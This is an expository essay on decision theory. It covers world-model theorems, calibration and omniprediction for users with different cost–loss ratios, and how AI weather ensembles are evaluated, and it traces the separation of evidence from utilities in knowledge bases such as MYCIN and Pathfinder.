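All of these results show only that an agent must make the distinctions its goals test. Nayebi gives an example about causes. Suppose half of an orchard's trees survive the winter if the grower sprays them, and half survive if she doesn't. Spraying may do nothing, or it may save exactly the trees that would have died and kill exactly those that would have survived. Every plan has the same results in both cases, so no goal about future harvests could require her to know which is true, although she would need to know it to say whether spraying killed a particular tree.

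The theorems also do not show that an agent keeps its beliefs apart from its goals. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Similarly, the bureau's table of 2,200 responses contains the information in its forecasts, because anyone who looked up which growers should protect their crops could work out roughly what the forecast was. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, which extends Conant and Ashby's result to regulators with imperfect information, notes the same limitation in all the theorems of this kind that it discusses. They concern how a regulator's acts depend on its inputs and leave its internal structure open.

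An agent is unlikely to use a table, however, because there are so many goals. By Cifuentes's way of counting, an environment with only two states and two acts has more than 10⁷⁷ either-or goals of depth two. No agent could store a response to each, so one that did well at all of them would have to work out its responses from something more compact. A model of the transitions is an obvious candidate, since it needs only four independent probabilities in this environment. But this argument relies on limits on storage as well as the theorems. Richens and colleagues' proof uses only about *n* goals for each transition, and an agent that faced only those goals could use a table.

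The theorems also avoid the ambiguity between beliefs and values that troubled Savage and Jeffrey, because the observer knows the agent's goals. Success at a goal counts the same in every state, so nobody can explain a choice by supposing that the agent thinks an outcome less likely but values it more. Richens and colleagues add that Savage's method can assign beliefs to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. Their own method recovers the true probabilities if the agent does well in the real environment, or the agent's model if it does well only according to that model. In either case, the method doesn't help an observer who has to infer the goals and beliefs together.

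### Fitness and truth in perception

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about whether evolution favours accurate perception. Donald Hoffman, Chetan Prakash and their colleagues argue that it doesn't. In their "fitness beats truth" theorem, published in 2021, two kinds of creature compete by choosing between options that they can perceive only imperfectly. The "truth" creature works out the most probable state of each option and picks the one whose most probable state would be best for it. The "fitness" creature picks the option with the highest expected payoff. If we choose the payoffs and prior probabilities at random, the chance that the fitness creature does strictly better is at least

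(N − 3)/(N − 1)

where N is the number of different percepts the creatures can have. With 10 percepts this is 78%, and with 100 it is 98%.

Suppose a red fruit has a 0.6 probability of being ripe and a 0.4 probability of being poisonous. Eating it is worth 10 if it is ripe and −20 if it is poisonous, while eating a green fruit is always worth 3. The truth creature concludes that the red fruit is ripe and eats it, for an expected payoff of 6 − 8 = −2. The fitness creature eats the green fruit and gets 3.

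But the fitness creature's choice depends on the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a creature that kept the whole posterior and applied its utilities afterwards would choose the green fruit too. The truth creature loses because it accepts the most probable hypothesis and ignores its uncertainty, which Jeffrey told scientists not to do. The theorem is therefore a good argument against acting on best guesses, but not against keeping beliefs separate from utilities. It leaves open whether evolution would produce creatures that keep the posterior, since a creature that perceived only expected payoffs would do equally well.

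Marlene Berke, Robert Walter-Terrill, Julian Jara-Ettinger and Brian Scholl answered in 2022 that this holds only for creatures with a single goal. A person may want a stick as kindling and later as a weapon, but it looks the same both times. They simulated the evolution of perceptual systems that had to serve several unrelated goals without changing to suit each one. As the number of goals increased, the most successful systems represented the world more accurately, until perceiving usefulness differed little from perceiving the truth.

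A small example shows why. Suppose sticks come in four lengths.

| Length | Good for kindling | Good as a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes |

A creature that only makes fires needs two percepts, one for sticks of length 2 or 3 and another for sticks of length 1 or 4, so it can't tell the shortest sticks from the longest. A creature that only fights also needs two, but divides the sticks differently. A creature that does both needs four percepts, one for each length.

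If the agent's perception could change with its goal, two percepts at a time would be enough. Berke and colleagues assume that it can't, and this assumption plays the same role as the timing in Wentworth's theorem, where a player must decide what to remember before she knows which game she will play. The goals must also differ enough, because a second use for sticks that again favoured lengths 2 and 3 would not require any new percepts.

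Hoffman could still reply that the four percepts don't have to resemble lengths. A creature that saw the sticks as four colours, in no particular order, would choose just as well for both purposes. It would have all the information about length that it needed, but for a new purpose it would have to learn separately what each colour was good for.

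## Whether one forecast can serve users whose goals are unknown

The theorems about many goals show what an agent must know if it already succeeds. A weather bureau has the opposite problem, because it must publish a forecast from limited data and an imperfect model before any grower tells it her cost–loss ratio. If its probabilities were exact, every grower could apply the rule p > C/L and none could do better. They aren't exact, so it matters which errors the bureau can make without harming people whose goals it doesn't know.

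Rounding the forecast to a yes or a no harms some growers, such as the one with a ratio of 0.1 who hears "no frost" when the chance is 0.3. A good accuracy score doesn't rule out this kind of harm. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with forecasts that are always 0% or 100%. Suppose it freezes on half the nights of a month, and the bureau is right on 80% of the frosty nights and 80% of the others. Its Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is 0.20. This is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting frost as 1 and no frost as 0. A bureau that says 50% every night scores 0.25, which is worse. Here is what three growers with 100 units at risk would lose on an average night if they believed each forecast.

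| Cost–loss ratio | Always 50% | 0% or 100% | 20% or 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 35 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 55 | 50 |

The forecasts with the better Brier score are worse for two of the three growers. The right-hand column shows the results if the bureau checks its records, finds that frost followed 20% of its "0%" forecasts and 80% of its "100%" forecasts, and announces 20% and 80% instead. The bureau knows no more about the weather than before, but no grower now does worse than she would with the constant 50% forecast.

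### What calibration guarantees

A forecaster is calibrated if it freezes on 20% of the nights when she says 20%, on 80% of the nights when she says 80%, and so on for every number she uses. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees that calibration gives to anyone who takes her forecasts at face value. The first, "no surprises", means that the user's average loss is what the forecasts led her to expect. The 0% and 100% forecasts don't meet this guarantee, since the grower with a ratio of 0.1 who believes them expects to lose 5 units a night, because she pays 10 on half the nights, but actually loses 15. The second, "no regrets", means that no other way of responding to the announced numbers would have given the user a lower average loss.

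Small errors in calibration do limited harm. A grower chooses the wrong act only if her ratio lies between the forecast and the true frequency, so her average loss from the error is at most the gap between the two times the amount she has at risk. If the bureau says 0% when the frequency is 20%, a grower with 100 units at risk loses at most 20 on average by believing it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar bound for users with any number of possible acts.

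But a calibrated forecast can be useless. If it freezes on 15% of spring nights, a bureau that announces 15% every night is perfectly calibrated and tells growers nothing they couldn't find in an almanac.

The usual measure of calibration error is also very sensitive to tiny changes in the forecasts. Suppose it freezes on half the nights and a forecaster says 50% every night, so her calibration error is zero. Now suppose she instead says 50.01% and 50.02% on two frosty nights, 49.99% and 49.98% on two nights without frost, and goes on like this, never repeating a number. Each forecast is slightly closer to the truth than 50% was, but frost now follows each number either always or never. Her calibration error rises to about half the number of nights, although nobody's decisions have become worse.

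Kleinberg and colleagues therefore measure the harm directly. Their *U-calibration error* is the largest total regret of any user with bounded utilities, compared with someone who knew the overall frequency of frost and acted on it every night. It stays small in the example of the tiny changes. It is also easier to keep low when the weather can follow any sequence. Calibration error over T nights then grows at least as fast as T^0.528, whatever the forecaster does, but Kleinberg and colleagues give a randomised method whose U-calibration error grows only as √T, the best rate even for a forecaster who knows the user's utilities in advance.

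For yes-or-no events, checking users like the growers, who change their act at a single probability, is nearly enough to find the worst-off user, because no user's regret can be more than twice the highest regret among users of this kind. When there are several possible outcomes, a forecaster can be well calibrated about each one separately and still mislead someone whose decision depends on all of them.

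A bureau may also want to test a forecasting model it already has. A natural test measures how much any user could gain by adjusting the forecasts before acting on them, as the grower with a ratio of 0.1 would gain by reading "0%" as 20%. If users may make any adjustment, no finite amount of data is enough to measure this gain, because a forecaster may never use the same number twice. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues show that the problem becomes manageable if adjustments can't reverse the order of any two forecasts.

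In that case an old method works well. Suppose a bureau has forecast a 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% chance of a freeze on 100 nights each, and it froze on 5, 25, 19 and 50 of those nights, respectively. It froze more often after the 20% forecasts than after the 30% ones, so the bureau pools those 200 nights and gets 22%. From now on it announces 5%, 22%, 22% and 50% in place of the original four forecasts. With enough data, this single correction does nearly as well for every user as the best order-preserving adjustment tailored to that user.

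### Competing with a limited class of rules

None of these guarantees requires the bureau to make good use of its measurements. The ideal forecast is the true probability of frost given everything the bureau has measured. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that giving every possible user the best possible decisions is about as hard as learning those true probabilities. If a bureau takes ten measurements and assumes only that the probability of frost varies smoothly with them, its error may shrink no faster than n^(−1/12), where n is the number of past nights. At that rate, the bureau would need about 4,000 times as much data to halve its error.

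Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, set a more modest target. They fix a class C of rules, each of which turns measurements x directly into an act, and a family of losses ℓ. A predictor f is an *omnipredictor* if, for every loss in the family, there is a function k from probabilities to acts such that

average loss of k(f(x)) ≤ lowest average loss of any rule c(x) in C + δ

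where δ is a small allowance for error. The user may pick the best rule in C for her own loss, while the bureau must fix f without knowing that loss. For a grower, k is the usual rule of protecting when the forecast is above her ratio. She doesn't need the measurements or the past data.

Ordinary training doesn't achieve this. In an example adapted from Gopalan and colleagues, suppose a bureau measures dryness and wind, each on a scale from 0.1 to 1, and the probability of frost is

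dryness / (dryness + wind)

A grower with a ratio of 0.5 should protect her crop when dryness exceeds wind, and a grower with a ratio of 0.1 should protect hers when dryness exceeds a ninth of the wind. On a graph of dryness against wind, these rules are straight lines with different slopes. A bureau that learned only the first line could not work out the second from it, but if it learned the probability, it could serve both growers.

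### Calibration within groups

Gopalan and colleagues build omnipredictors with *multicalibration*. One of them, Omer Reingold, helped introduce it in 2018 to stop predictors from treating some groups of people unfairly. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) describes multicalibration as requiring forecasts to be unbiased given both the forecast itself and membership in any of a large collection of overlapping groups.

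For example, suppose a bureau forecasts a 20% chance of frost for both a hill orchard and a valley orchard on a set of nights. Frost occurs on 10% of the nights on the hill and 30% in the valley, so the forecast is calibrated overall. A valley grower with a ratio of 0.25 does nothing and has an expected loss of 30, though protection would have cost 25. A hill grower with a ratio of 0.15 pays 15 to avoid an expected loss of 10. Requiring calibration within each orchard would correct both mistakes, because the bureau would have to forecast 10% on the hill and 30% in the valley. Calibration could also be required on clear nights, on nights with a north wind, and on clear nights in the valley.

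The argument that multicalibration is enough takes all the cases with the same forecast, say 20%, and compares the user with a rival who follows some rule from C.

1. The rival's acts may vary from night to night. Replace them with two acts, her average act on the nights when it freezes and her average act on the nights when it doesn't. If the loss is convex, meaning that an average of two acts is never worse than the average of their losses, this can only help her.
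2. Multicalibration means that, among these nights, the rule's output is almost uncorrelated with frost. The two averages must therefore be nearly equal, and the rival might as well do the same thing every night.
3. It freezes on 20% of these nights, so the best single act is the best act for a probability of 20%. The user already chooses that act by believing the forecast.

The rival therefore has almost no advantage, whatever the forecast. If "protect in the valley" were still a useful rule on nights with a 20% forecast, being in the valley would be correlated with frost on those nights, and the forecast would not be multicalibrated.

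The argument needs losses that are convex and don't change too steeply with the act. It covers rivals who use weighted sums of a few rules in C, but not necessarily those who act when such a sum passes a cutoff. Gopalan and colleagues give counterexamples for cutoff rules and for nonconvex losses.

*Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to users who care about different losses and different groups. An intensive-care doctor and an actuary, for example, might use the same predicted risk of death for different patients and purposes. The method needs about 1/ε³ cases to come within ε of the best rule for a large group, or about 1/ε² if the predictor may be random. Both figures grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups and rules. The predictor has to be right on average over all the cases with forecasts at or below each cutoff, which is less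 demanding than full calibration. This is enough because a grower with a ratio of 0.4, for example, needs to know only whether the forecast is above 0.4.

### What generality costs

Serving everyone through multicalibration takes more data than necessary. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that with n past cases, its error can't be guaranteed to shrink faster than n^(−2/5), whereas other methods of omniprediction achieve about n^(−1/2), the same rate as learning for a single known loss. With 100,000 cases, these are 0.01 and about 0.003, ignoring constants. Multicalibration is slower because nobody can check a forecaster's calibration unless she uses each number many times. That limits her to a few numbers, but she needs many to follow how the risk varies with the measurements.

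Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that this gap depends on measuring calibration one forecast value at a time, and disappears with the less demanding check at cutoffs. They also prove that an omnipredictor doesn't have to be calibrated, or even right on average.

To see why, suppose it freezes on half the nights, in a pattern that no rule in C can detect. A bureau that always says 50% is an omnipredictor, because no rule in C can beat it. Now suppose the bureau says 100% on the frosty nights and 50% on the rest. Every user does at least as well as before, so the bureau is still an omnipredictor. But its average forecast is now 75%, although it freezes on only 50% of nights. A grower with a ratio of 0.4 protects her crop every night, including the half when there is no frost.

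An omnipredictor guarantees only that a user does about as well as the best rule in C, and here every rule in C is useless. The grower could do much better by noticing that it never freezes after a forecast of 50%. A stronger guarantee adds that a user's advantage over each rule must be as large as the forecasts imply. Casacuberta and colleagues show that this guarantee does require a form of calibration.

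Forecasting several outcomes also takes more cases. The method that Hu, Tian and Yang (2026) give in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* needs about 1/ε^(k+1) cases when there are k possible outcomes. If ε is 0.1, that is around 100,000 cases for four kinds of night, compared with about 100 for the best methods for frost or no frost. They note that, by a lower bound from an earlier paper, the number of cases must grow exponentially in k for any method that works through calibration, as theirs does.

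### How little a forecast has to keep

A forecast that serves a whole family of losses can still be simple. In *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores*, Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues (2026) study forecasts built from weighted sums of the measurements, which they call linear scores.

Suppose growers have heaters with a dial. Each unit of heat saves one unit of crop if there is a frost, and each further unit costs at least as much as the one before. A grower should turn the dial up until the cost of the next unit equals the probability of frost. Growers differ in how quickly their costs rise. Each could set her dial directly by a linear score, and the best weights might differ for every grower.

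Bateni and colleagues prove that one linear score is enough for every grower. A single set of weights produces the score, and a single curve that never slopes down turns it into a probability. With the right weights and curve, every grower who acts on this probability does at least as well as she would with her own best linear score. This holds even if frost doesn't depend on the measurements in any simple way. An earlier method needed about 1/ε² scores to come within ε of this result, or around 10,000 for an error of 0.01. With K possible outcomes and d measurements, the worst case requires d or K − 1 scores, whichever is smaller. A bureau that takes ten measurements and distinguishes four kinds of night would need at most three.

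The theorem has several conditions:

- The measurements stay within fixed limits, and the same cap applies to the size of the weights in the forecast and in the growers' own rules.
- The cost of the next unit on the dial rises without jumps, and there is a common limit on how steeply it rises.
- The growers' own rules set the dial at the score itself. A rule that turns the heaters fully on when the score passes a cutoff doesn't count.

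The last condition matters in the example of dryness and wind, where the best cutoff rules for different growers use different weights, so no single score could match them all. The theorem also shows only that the right weights and curve exist. For two or three outcomes and smooth enough losses, about 1/ε² cases are enough to learn them, but Bateni and colleagues don't give a fast general method for doing so.

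A wider family of losses can make the task impossible. In *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026) study forecasts made one night at a time, when the weather can follow any sequence. A loss is *proper* if a forecaster does best by stating the probability she believes, and any user's loss becomes proper once the user picks the best act for each forecast. The table shows how the bureau's regret, measured against a fixed list of rival forecasters, grows over T nights, ignoring logarithmic factors.

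| Losses the bureau must serve | Growth of regret |
|---|---|
| Squared error and log loss | None |
| All mixable proper losses | T^(1/3) |
| All losses with limited slope | √T |
| All bounded proper losses | T |

Mixable losses include squared error and log loss but exclude any loss that jumps at a particular probability. One method achieves the first three rates at once, and the T^(1/3) rate can't be improved. In the bottom row, the bureau's average regret per night never shrinks, even with only two rivals whose forecasts are very simple. The difficulty comes from users who switch acts at a single threshold, as the growers do. In the proof, the two rivals' forecasts always differ by 0.25, and whatever the weather does, there is some threshold at which a user of one rival's forecasts would have made no mistakes, but the bureau can't know in advance which threshold.

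This doesn't contradict the √T rate for U-calibration, where the bureau competed only with someone who gave the same forecast every night. It also doesn't apply when the nights are independent and follow a stable pattern. In that case, Gibbs and Tibshirani's methods work for users with any threshold if the class of rivals is simple enough.

### Scoring weather forecasts for every user

Meteorologists already evaluate forecasts across the whole range of cost–loss ratios. They make an *ensemble* by running a model many times with small differences, and take the share of runs with frost as the probability of frost. For each ratio, they then calculate the forecast's relative economic value:

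value = (expense with climate records − expense with the forecast) / (expense with climate records − expense with perfect forecasts)

A value of 0 means the forecast is no better than knowing the average frequency, and 1 means it is perfect. In Wilks's illustration, where it freezes on 30% of nights, the grower with a ratio of 0.7 loses an average of 30 units a night without forecasts and 27.9 with probability forecasts. With perfect forecasts she would pay 70 units on 30% of nights, an average of 21 a night. The probability forecasts therefore save her 2.1 of a possible 9 units, which gives them a value of 0.23. The yes-or-no forecasts raise her average loss to 35.1 units, so their value is −0.57.

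*Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) explains that a forecast is most valuable to the user whose cost-loss ratio equals the average frequency of the event. Without a forecast, this user has no reason to prefer protecting over doing nothing, so a little information can be enough to decide between them. When the event is rarer, the users who gain most have lower ratios.

AI models can produce ensembles with much less computing, and some of these ensembles are more valuable to users than the best conventional ones. *GenCast* (2023) considers a case of extreme heat in which preparing relief supplies costs a twentieth as much as the harm to an unprepared population. At that ratio, the AI ensemble was 1.9 times as valuable as the ensemble from the European weather centre, ECMWF, and it was also more valuable at other ratios.

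Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, turned an AI model that gave a single forecast into an ensemble of 49. They compared the two on unusually high or low temperatures, winds and pressures, at the cost–loss ratio where each was most valuable. The ensemble's value was higher by 0.17 to 0.31, depending on the lead time. Ten days ahead, the single forecast's value was at most 0.07, while the ensemble's reached 0.32. The ensemble was still less accurate than ECMWF's ensemble.

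Users with very low ratios are the hardest to serve. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that the models it tested provided little or no value for rain or wind when the ratio was below 0.01. Ensemble size may be part of the reason, since a 50-member ensemble can't give a probability between 0 and 2%.

Published values can also overstate how useful a forecast is. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which predicts heavy rain up to six hours ahead, tries every probability at which a user might start to protect herself and reports the best result for each cost–loss ratio. This shows what a user could gain if she knew how to correct the forecasts. If the forecasts are miscalibrated, a user who takes them at face value will gain less.

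*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) tests forecasts on users who do believe them. It compares an AI ensemble with ECMWF's for frost protection in Europe, using invented but plausible costs for growers whose crops die at different temperatures. By the usual measures, the two ensembles were about equally good at predicting temperature 15 days ahead. Using the AI ensemble instead of ECMWF's lowered costs by up to 15% for growers of hardy crops, but raised them by up to 11% for some growers of crops that are easily damaged by cold. The differences were much smaller for wind farms deciding how much power to promise, probably because those decisions depend on the whole range of wind speeds. Raeth and Ludwig suggest training weather models on the costs of particular users, which is a form of decision-focused learning.

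## Whether knowledge can be stored before its use is known

A weather bureau knows its users will ask about the weather, even if it doesn't know their cost–loss ratios. People who build a *knowledge base*, a store of facts for a computer program to reason from, often want it to serve purposes nobody has thought of yet. They have argued since the 1950s about how far this is possible.

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed a program called the advice taker, which would work out what to do from a stock of general statements. In his example, a man at home wants to get to the airport, and the program needs 16 premises to conclude that he should walk to his car and drive. McCarthy expected 14 of them to be in its memory already, including that the car is at home and that the county is drivable. The other two are specific to the occasion, namely that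 the man is at his desk and that his goal is want(at(I, airport)). If he wanted to go somewhere else in the county, the program could reuse nearly all of the other premises.

McCarthy compared giving a machine statements with giving it orders. An order such as "walk to the car" is faster to carry out, and the machine needs no prior knowledge to follow it. A statement such as "the car is at home" can have consequences that its author did not foresee, and its effect depends less on what the machine has already been told.

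But reasoning from everything it knows at once would take the program too long. McCarthy therefore suggested filing facts under the goals they serve, even though most of the facts don't mention anyone's goals. The program would look under "want to be at the airport", then under "want to be at x", and then under "want x".

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel found another difficulty in the discussion after McCarthy's talk. The program used the rule that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. This works for a desk in a house in a county. But a man "at" his desk is only near it, and if nearness could be chained, everything would be near everything else. McCarthy's rule was good enough for planning a trip to the airport, but it would have given wrong answers in other problems.

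### Facts and know-how

By the 1970s this disagreement was known as the declarative–procedural controversy. Terry Winograd, whose program obeyed English instructions about toy blocks, described the two sides in 1975. Declarativists wanted to store facts separately from the methods that use them. Proceduralists thought knowledge was mostly know-how and should be stored as procedures for particular jobs.

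A grower who knows that a hard frost kills open blossom can use that fact to predict tonight's losses, to infer from healthy blossom that there was no hard frost last night, or to choose a variety that flowers late. A declarative program stores the fact once, while a procedural one needs a separate routine for each use. But the routine applies the fact directly, while the declarative program has to find it among thousands of others and determine that it is relevant. Winograd thought the underlying disagreement was about modularity. Separate facts are easy to add and correct, but a procedure can take advantage of the connections between them.

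Researchers at MIT tended to favour the procedural side. Goldstein and Papert, in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, argued that intelligence depends on using many diverse kinds of knowledge in procedural ways, rather than on a few uniform principles. Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, wanted larger chunks of knowledge, with facts and procedures more closely connected. McCarthy kept to his original aim, but admitted in *Generality in artificial intelligence* (1987) that no one knew how to make a general database of commonsense knowledge that any program could use.

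### Advice hidden in the evidence

Expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to a narrow field, were the first practical test of these ideas. The best known was MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to diagnose serious infections and recommend antibiotics. It eventually had about 500 rules. *Details of the Consultation System* quotes a typical one: if an organism stains a certain way, is rod-shaped and grows in air, it probably belongs to a certain family of bacteria. This conclusion has a strength of 0.8.

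The 0.8 is a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how strongly a rule's conditions support or count against its conclusion. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) says that most of MYCIN's certainty factors mixed probability with utility, though they look like measures of evidence alone. One rule suggested treating burned patients for the bacterium *Pseudomonas* and left out several other organisms that can infect burns. *Pseudomonas* often kills and resists most common antibiotics, so the rules gave it extra weight to make sure the program considered it.

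To see what this loses, suppose the rule's certainty factor is 0.8, but would be 0.4 if it reflected only the evidence. A positive certainty factor CF can be interpreted as multiplying the odds by 1/(1 − CF) (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992, *Toward Normative Expert Systems*). If 10% of comparable patients without burns have the infection, the two certainty factors give the following results.

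| What the factor includes | Certainty factor | Odds multiplied by | Probability of *Pseudomonas* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 0.4 | 1.67 | 0.16 |
| Evidence and danger | 0.8 | 5 | 0.36 |

A patient with a cost–loss ratio of 0.1 should get the drug at either number, so the extra weight does no harm. But for a patient with weak kidneys, the drug is riskier and the ratio is 0.25. She should go without it at 0.16, but a doctor who reads 0.36 as a probability will give it to her. A hospital that uses the rule to estimate its infections will expect 36 among 100 burned patients when it should expect 16. And if someone invents a safe and reliable cure for *Pseudomonas*, the reason for the extra weight disappears, but nobody can tell from the 0.8 how much to take off, because the same number could stand for strong evidence of a mild infection or weak evidence of a deadly one.

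MYCIN's developers discussed a remedy by email in 1976. They planned to separate the question of which organism a patient had from that of which organisms the treatment should cover. A doctor can think an organism unlikely and still choose a drug that would kill it.

The mixture mattered little for choosing treatment, the job MYCIN was built to do. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding all the certainty factors to coarser scales. When they allowed only 0, ±0.5 and ±1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in only three. Buchanan and Shortliffe think this is because a single drug works against many organisms. The rules would have been much less robust if used to identify the organism.

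Clancey discovered other gaps when he tried to reuse the rules to teach medical students, in a program called GUIDON. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug is deposited in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule includes neither the cause nor the harm. MYCIN could apply the rule without this information, but a student who knows only the rule can't judge whether to break it for a child with a deadly infection that no other drug would cure. The order of a rule's conditions also implied what to investigate first. Clancey later helped to rebuild the program as NEOMYCIN, which stored its diagnostic strategy separately from its medical facts.

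### Influence diagrams

The decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson had meanwhile developed the *influence diagram*, a notation that keeps evidence and advice apart, with separate nodes for uncertain facts, decisions and utilities. An influence diagram for the example of the burned patient would look like this.

| Node | Contents |
|---|---|
| Chance: *Pseudomonas* infection | Probability of 0.16 for a burned patient |
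| Decision: drug | Give it or withhold it |
| Utility | A loss of 100 for an untreated infection, and of 10 for taking the drug (25 with weak kidneys) |

An arrow into a chance node shows what its probabilities depend on, an arrow into a decision node shows what the decision-maker will know when she chooses, and an arrow into the utility node shows what the outcome depends on. If the drug always works, withholding it has an expected loss of 0.16 × 100 = 16, so the ordinary patient should take it, but the patient with weak kidneys should not. When a safer drug appears, someone has to change one entry in the utility node but can leave the medical evidence as it is.

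The chance nodes on their own form a *belief network*, which represents probabilities without any decision. Shortliffe, who had devised certainty factors for MYCIN, came to recommend these networks. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman conclude that the networks overcome many of the older method's limitations.

One advantage of a belief network is that it can store probabilities in the direction that changes least from place to place. A MYCIN-style rule goes from a finding to a disease, so an expert must choose its strength with some group of patients in mind. A network can instead store how often the finding appears with and without the disease, and each clinic can supply its own prior, as Hildreth's remote clients do. Heckerman and colleagues add that doctors find it easier to estimate how often a disease produces a finding than how often patients with the finding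 have the disease.

### Pathfinder

Heckerman and colleagues applied these ideas in Pathfinder, a program that helps pathologists identify diseases from slices of lymph node. It covers more than 60 diseases and over 100 features that a pathologist can see through a microscope. The user reports what she sees, and the program lists the diseases with their probabilities and suggests what to look for next.

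The program stores its utilities in a separate table, with a value for every combination of the disease a patient has and the disease the pathologist names. With 60 diseases, there are 3,600 combinations. The expert, Bharat Nathwani, reduced this to 1,296 by grouping diseases that have the same treatment and outlook, then avoided more than 80% of the remaining judgments by adding up separate harms, such as delayed treatment or needless surgery. The utilities still took about 60 hours, compared with about 85 for the belief network.

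Nathwani measured minor and major harms on one scale, using micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death. He would pay $20 to avoid one micromort, so an inconvenience he would pay $100 to avoid, such as two weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, counted as 5 micromorts. For serious mistakes, he imagined a pill that would either cure him or kill him painlessly, and stated the highest risk of death at which he would still take it.

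The utilities in the diagnostic program Pathfinder are one man's preferences, and patients' preferences differ. Suppose a patient has a 0.9 probability of mononucleosis, a mild infection, and a 0.1 probability of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. If it is cancer, she could die if treatment is delayed, but immediate treatment is gruelling and will probably make her sterile. Heckerman and colleagues found that Pathfinder's choice of diagnosis could change significantly when they replaced one patient's utilities with another's. They therefore have the program report only the probabilities, as Jeffrey thought scientists should, and leave the choice of diagnosis to the patient and her doctors.

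They do let the program recommend what to examine next, although it uses the same utilities to choose the most worthwhile observation. In an informal test, they replaced the utility table with a crude one that gave a diagnosis full utility if it was right about whether the disease was malignant, and none otherwise. The program often suggested similar observations, so rough utilities were enough for gathering evidence, though not for acting on it.

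Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, tested two versions of Pathfinder on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. Pathfinder 1 assumed that, once the disease is known, seeing one feature doesn't make another more likely. Pathfinder 2 represented the connections between features. A pathologist who was not a lymph-node specialist entered what she saw, and Nathwani gave his own probabilities based on her list.

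| | Pathfinder 1 | Pathfinder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nathwani's average rating of the probabilities, from 0 to 10 | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Cases where the best diagnosis was the same as with his probabilities | 47 | 50 |
| Average loss per case, in micromorts | 340 | 16 |

The bottom row uses the measure that loss-calibrated inference tries to minimise, with Nathwani's probabilities as the true posterior. The ratings differ by about one point in ten, but the losses differ by a factor of about 20. At $20 per micromort, the improvement was worth about $6,000 to each patient, so three cases would have covered the cost of the 40 or so extra hours of work.

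The difference in losses is less certain than the difference in ratings. All of Pathfinder 1's loss came from six cases, and there was an 8% chance of a more extreme result if the versions were equally good, compared with 0.7% for the ratings. Nathwani also supplied the programs' probabilities, the utilities and the standard of comparison, so the test measures how well Pathfinder reproduced his judgment, not how often it identified the true disease. Both versions kept probabilities apart from utilities, so the test can't show how much the separation improved the diagnoses. The separation did let the researchers score one set of probabilities by a patient's losses, and switch to a different patient's losses without consulting the pathologist again.

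### The interaction problem

Removing utilities from a knowledge base doesn't make it suitable for every task. In *Generic Tasks for Knowledge-Based Reasoning*, Bylander and Chandrasekaran (1987) argued that the best way to represent knowledge depends heavily on the problem it will help to solve and on the reasoning method applied to it. They called this the *interaction problem*. If they are right, an engineer who interviews an expert without knowing the task won't know what to ask or how to record the answers.

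Pathfinder's prior probabilities, for example, are for patients whose lymph node a surgeon has already removed. A family doctor who wants to know whether a swollen gland is serious can't use them, because most swollen glands never reach a pathologist. The program also assumes that exactly one disease is present, which is reasonable for one region of a lymph node but not for a whole patient, who may have several illnesses. Both choices come from the job of reading slides and have nothing to do with how bad the diseases are.

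The knowledge a program needs also depends on its method of reasoning. A program that sorts diseases into a tree needs a list of the findings that rule out a whole branch, while one that uses Bayes' rule needs estimates of how often each disease produces each finding. Answers collected from an expert for one program may be little help with the other.

Bylander and Chandrasekaran's solution was to identify a small number of *generic tasks*, such as classifying a case or choosing and refining a plan, and give each its own way of representing knowledge. *Towards a Functional Architecture for Intelligence Based on Generic Information Processing Tasks* (Chandrasekaran, 1987) compares general-purpose rules to assembly language, in which a programmer can write anything but only in tiny steps. Knowledge stored for a generic task can be used in many subjects that involve that task, but is harder to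 reuse for a different task in the same subject.

### Replies from KADS and ontology design

The *Proceedings of the Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems Workshop* (1986) include both Bylander and Chandrasekaran's argument and a rival approach from Simon Hayward, Bob Wielinga and Joost Breuker, who were developing a method called KADS. In KADS, an engineer describes the facts of a subject in one layer, the steps of reasoning in another, and the order of those steps in a third. The reasoning layer refers to roles, such as "hypothesis" and "finding", rather than to particular diseases, and a mapping shows which facts can fill each role.

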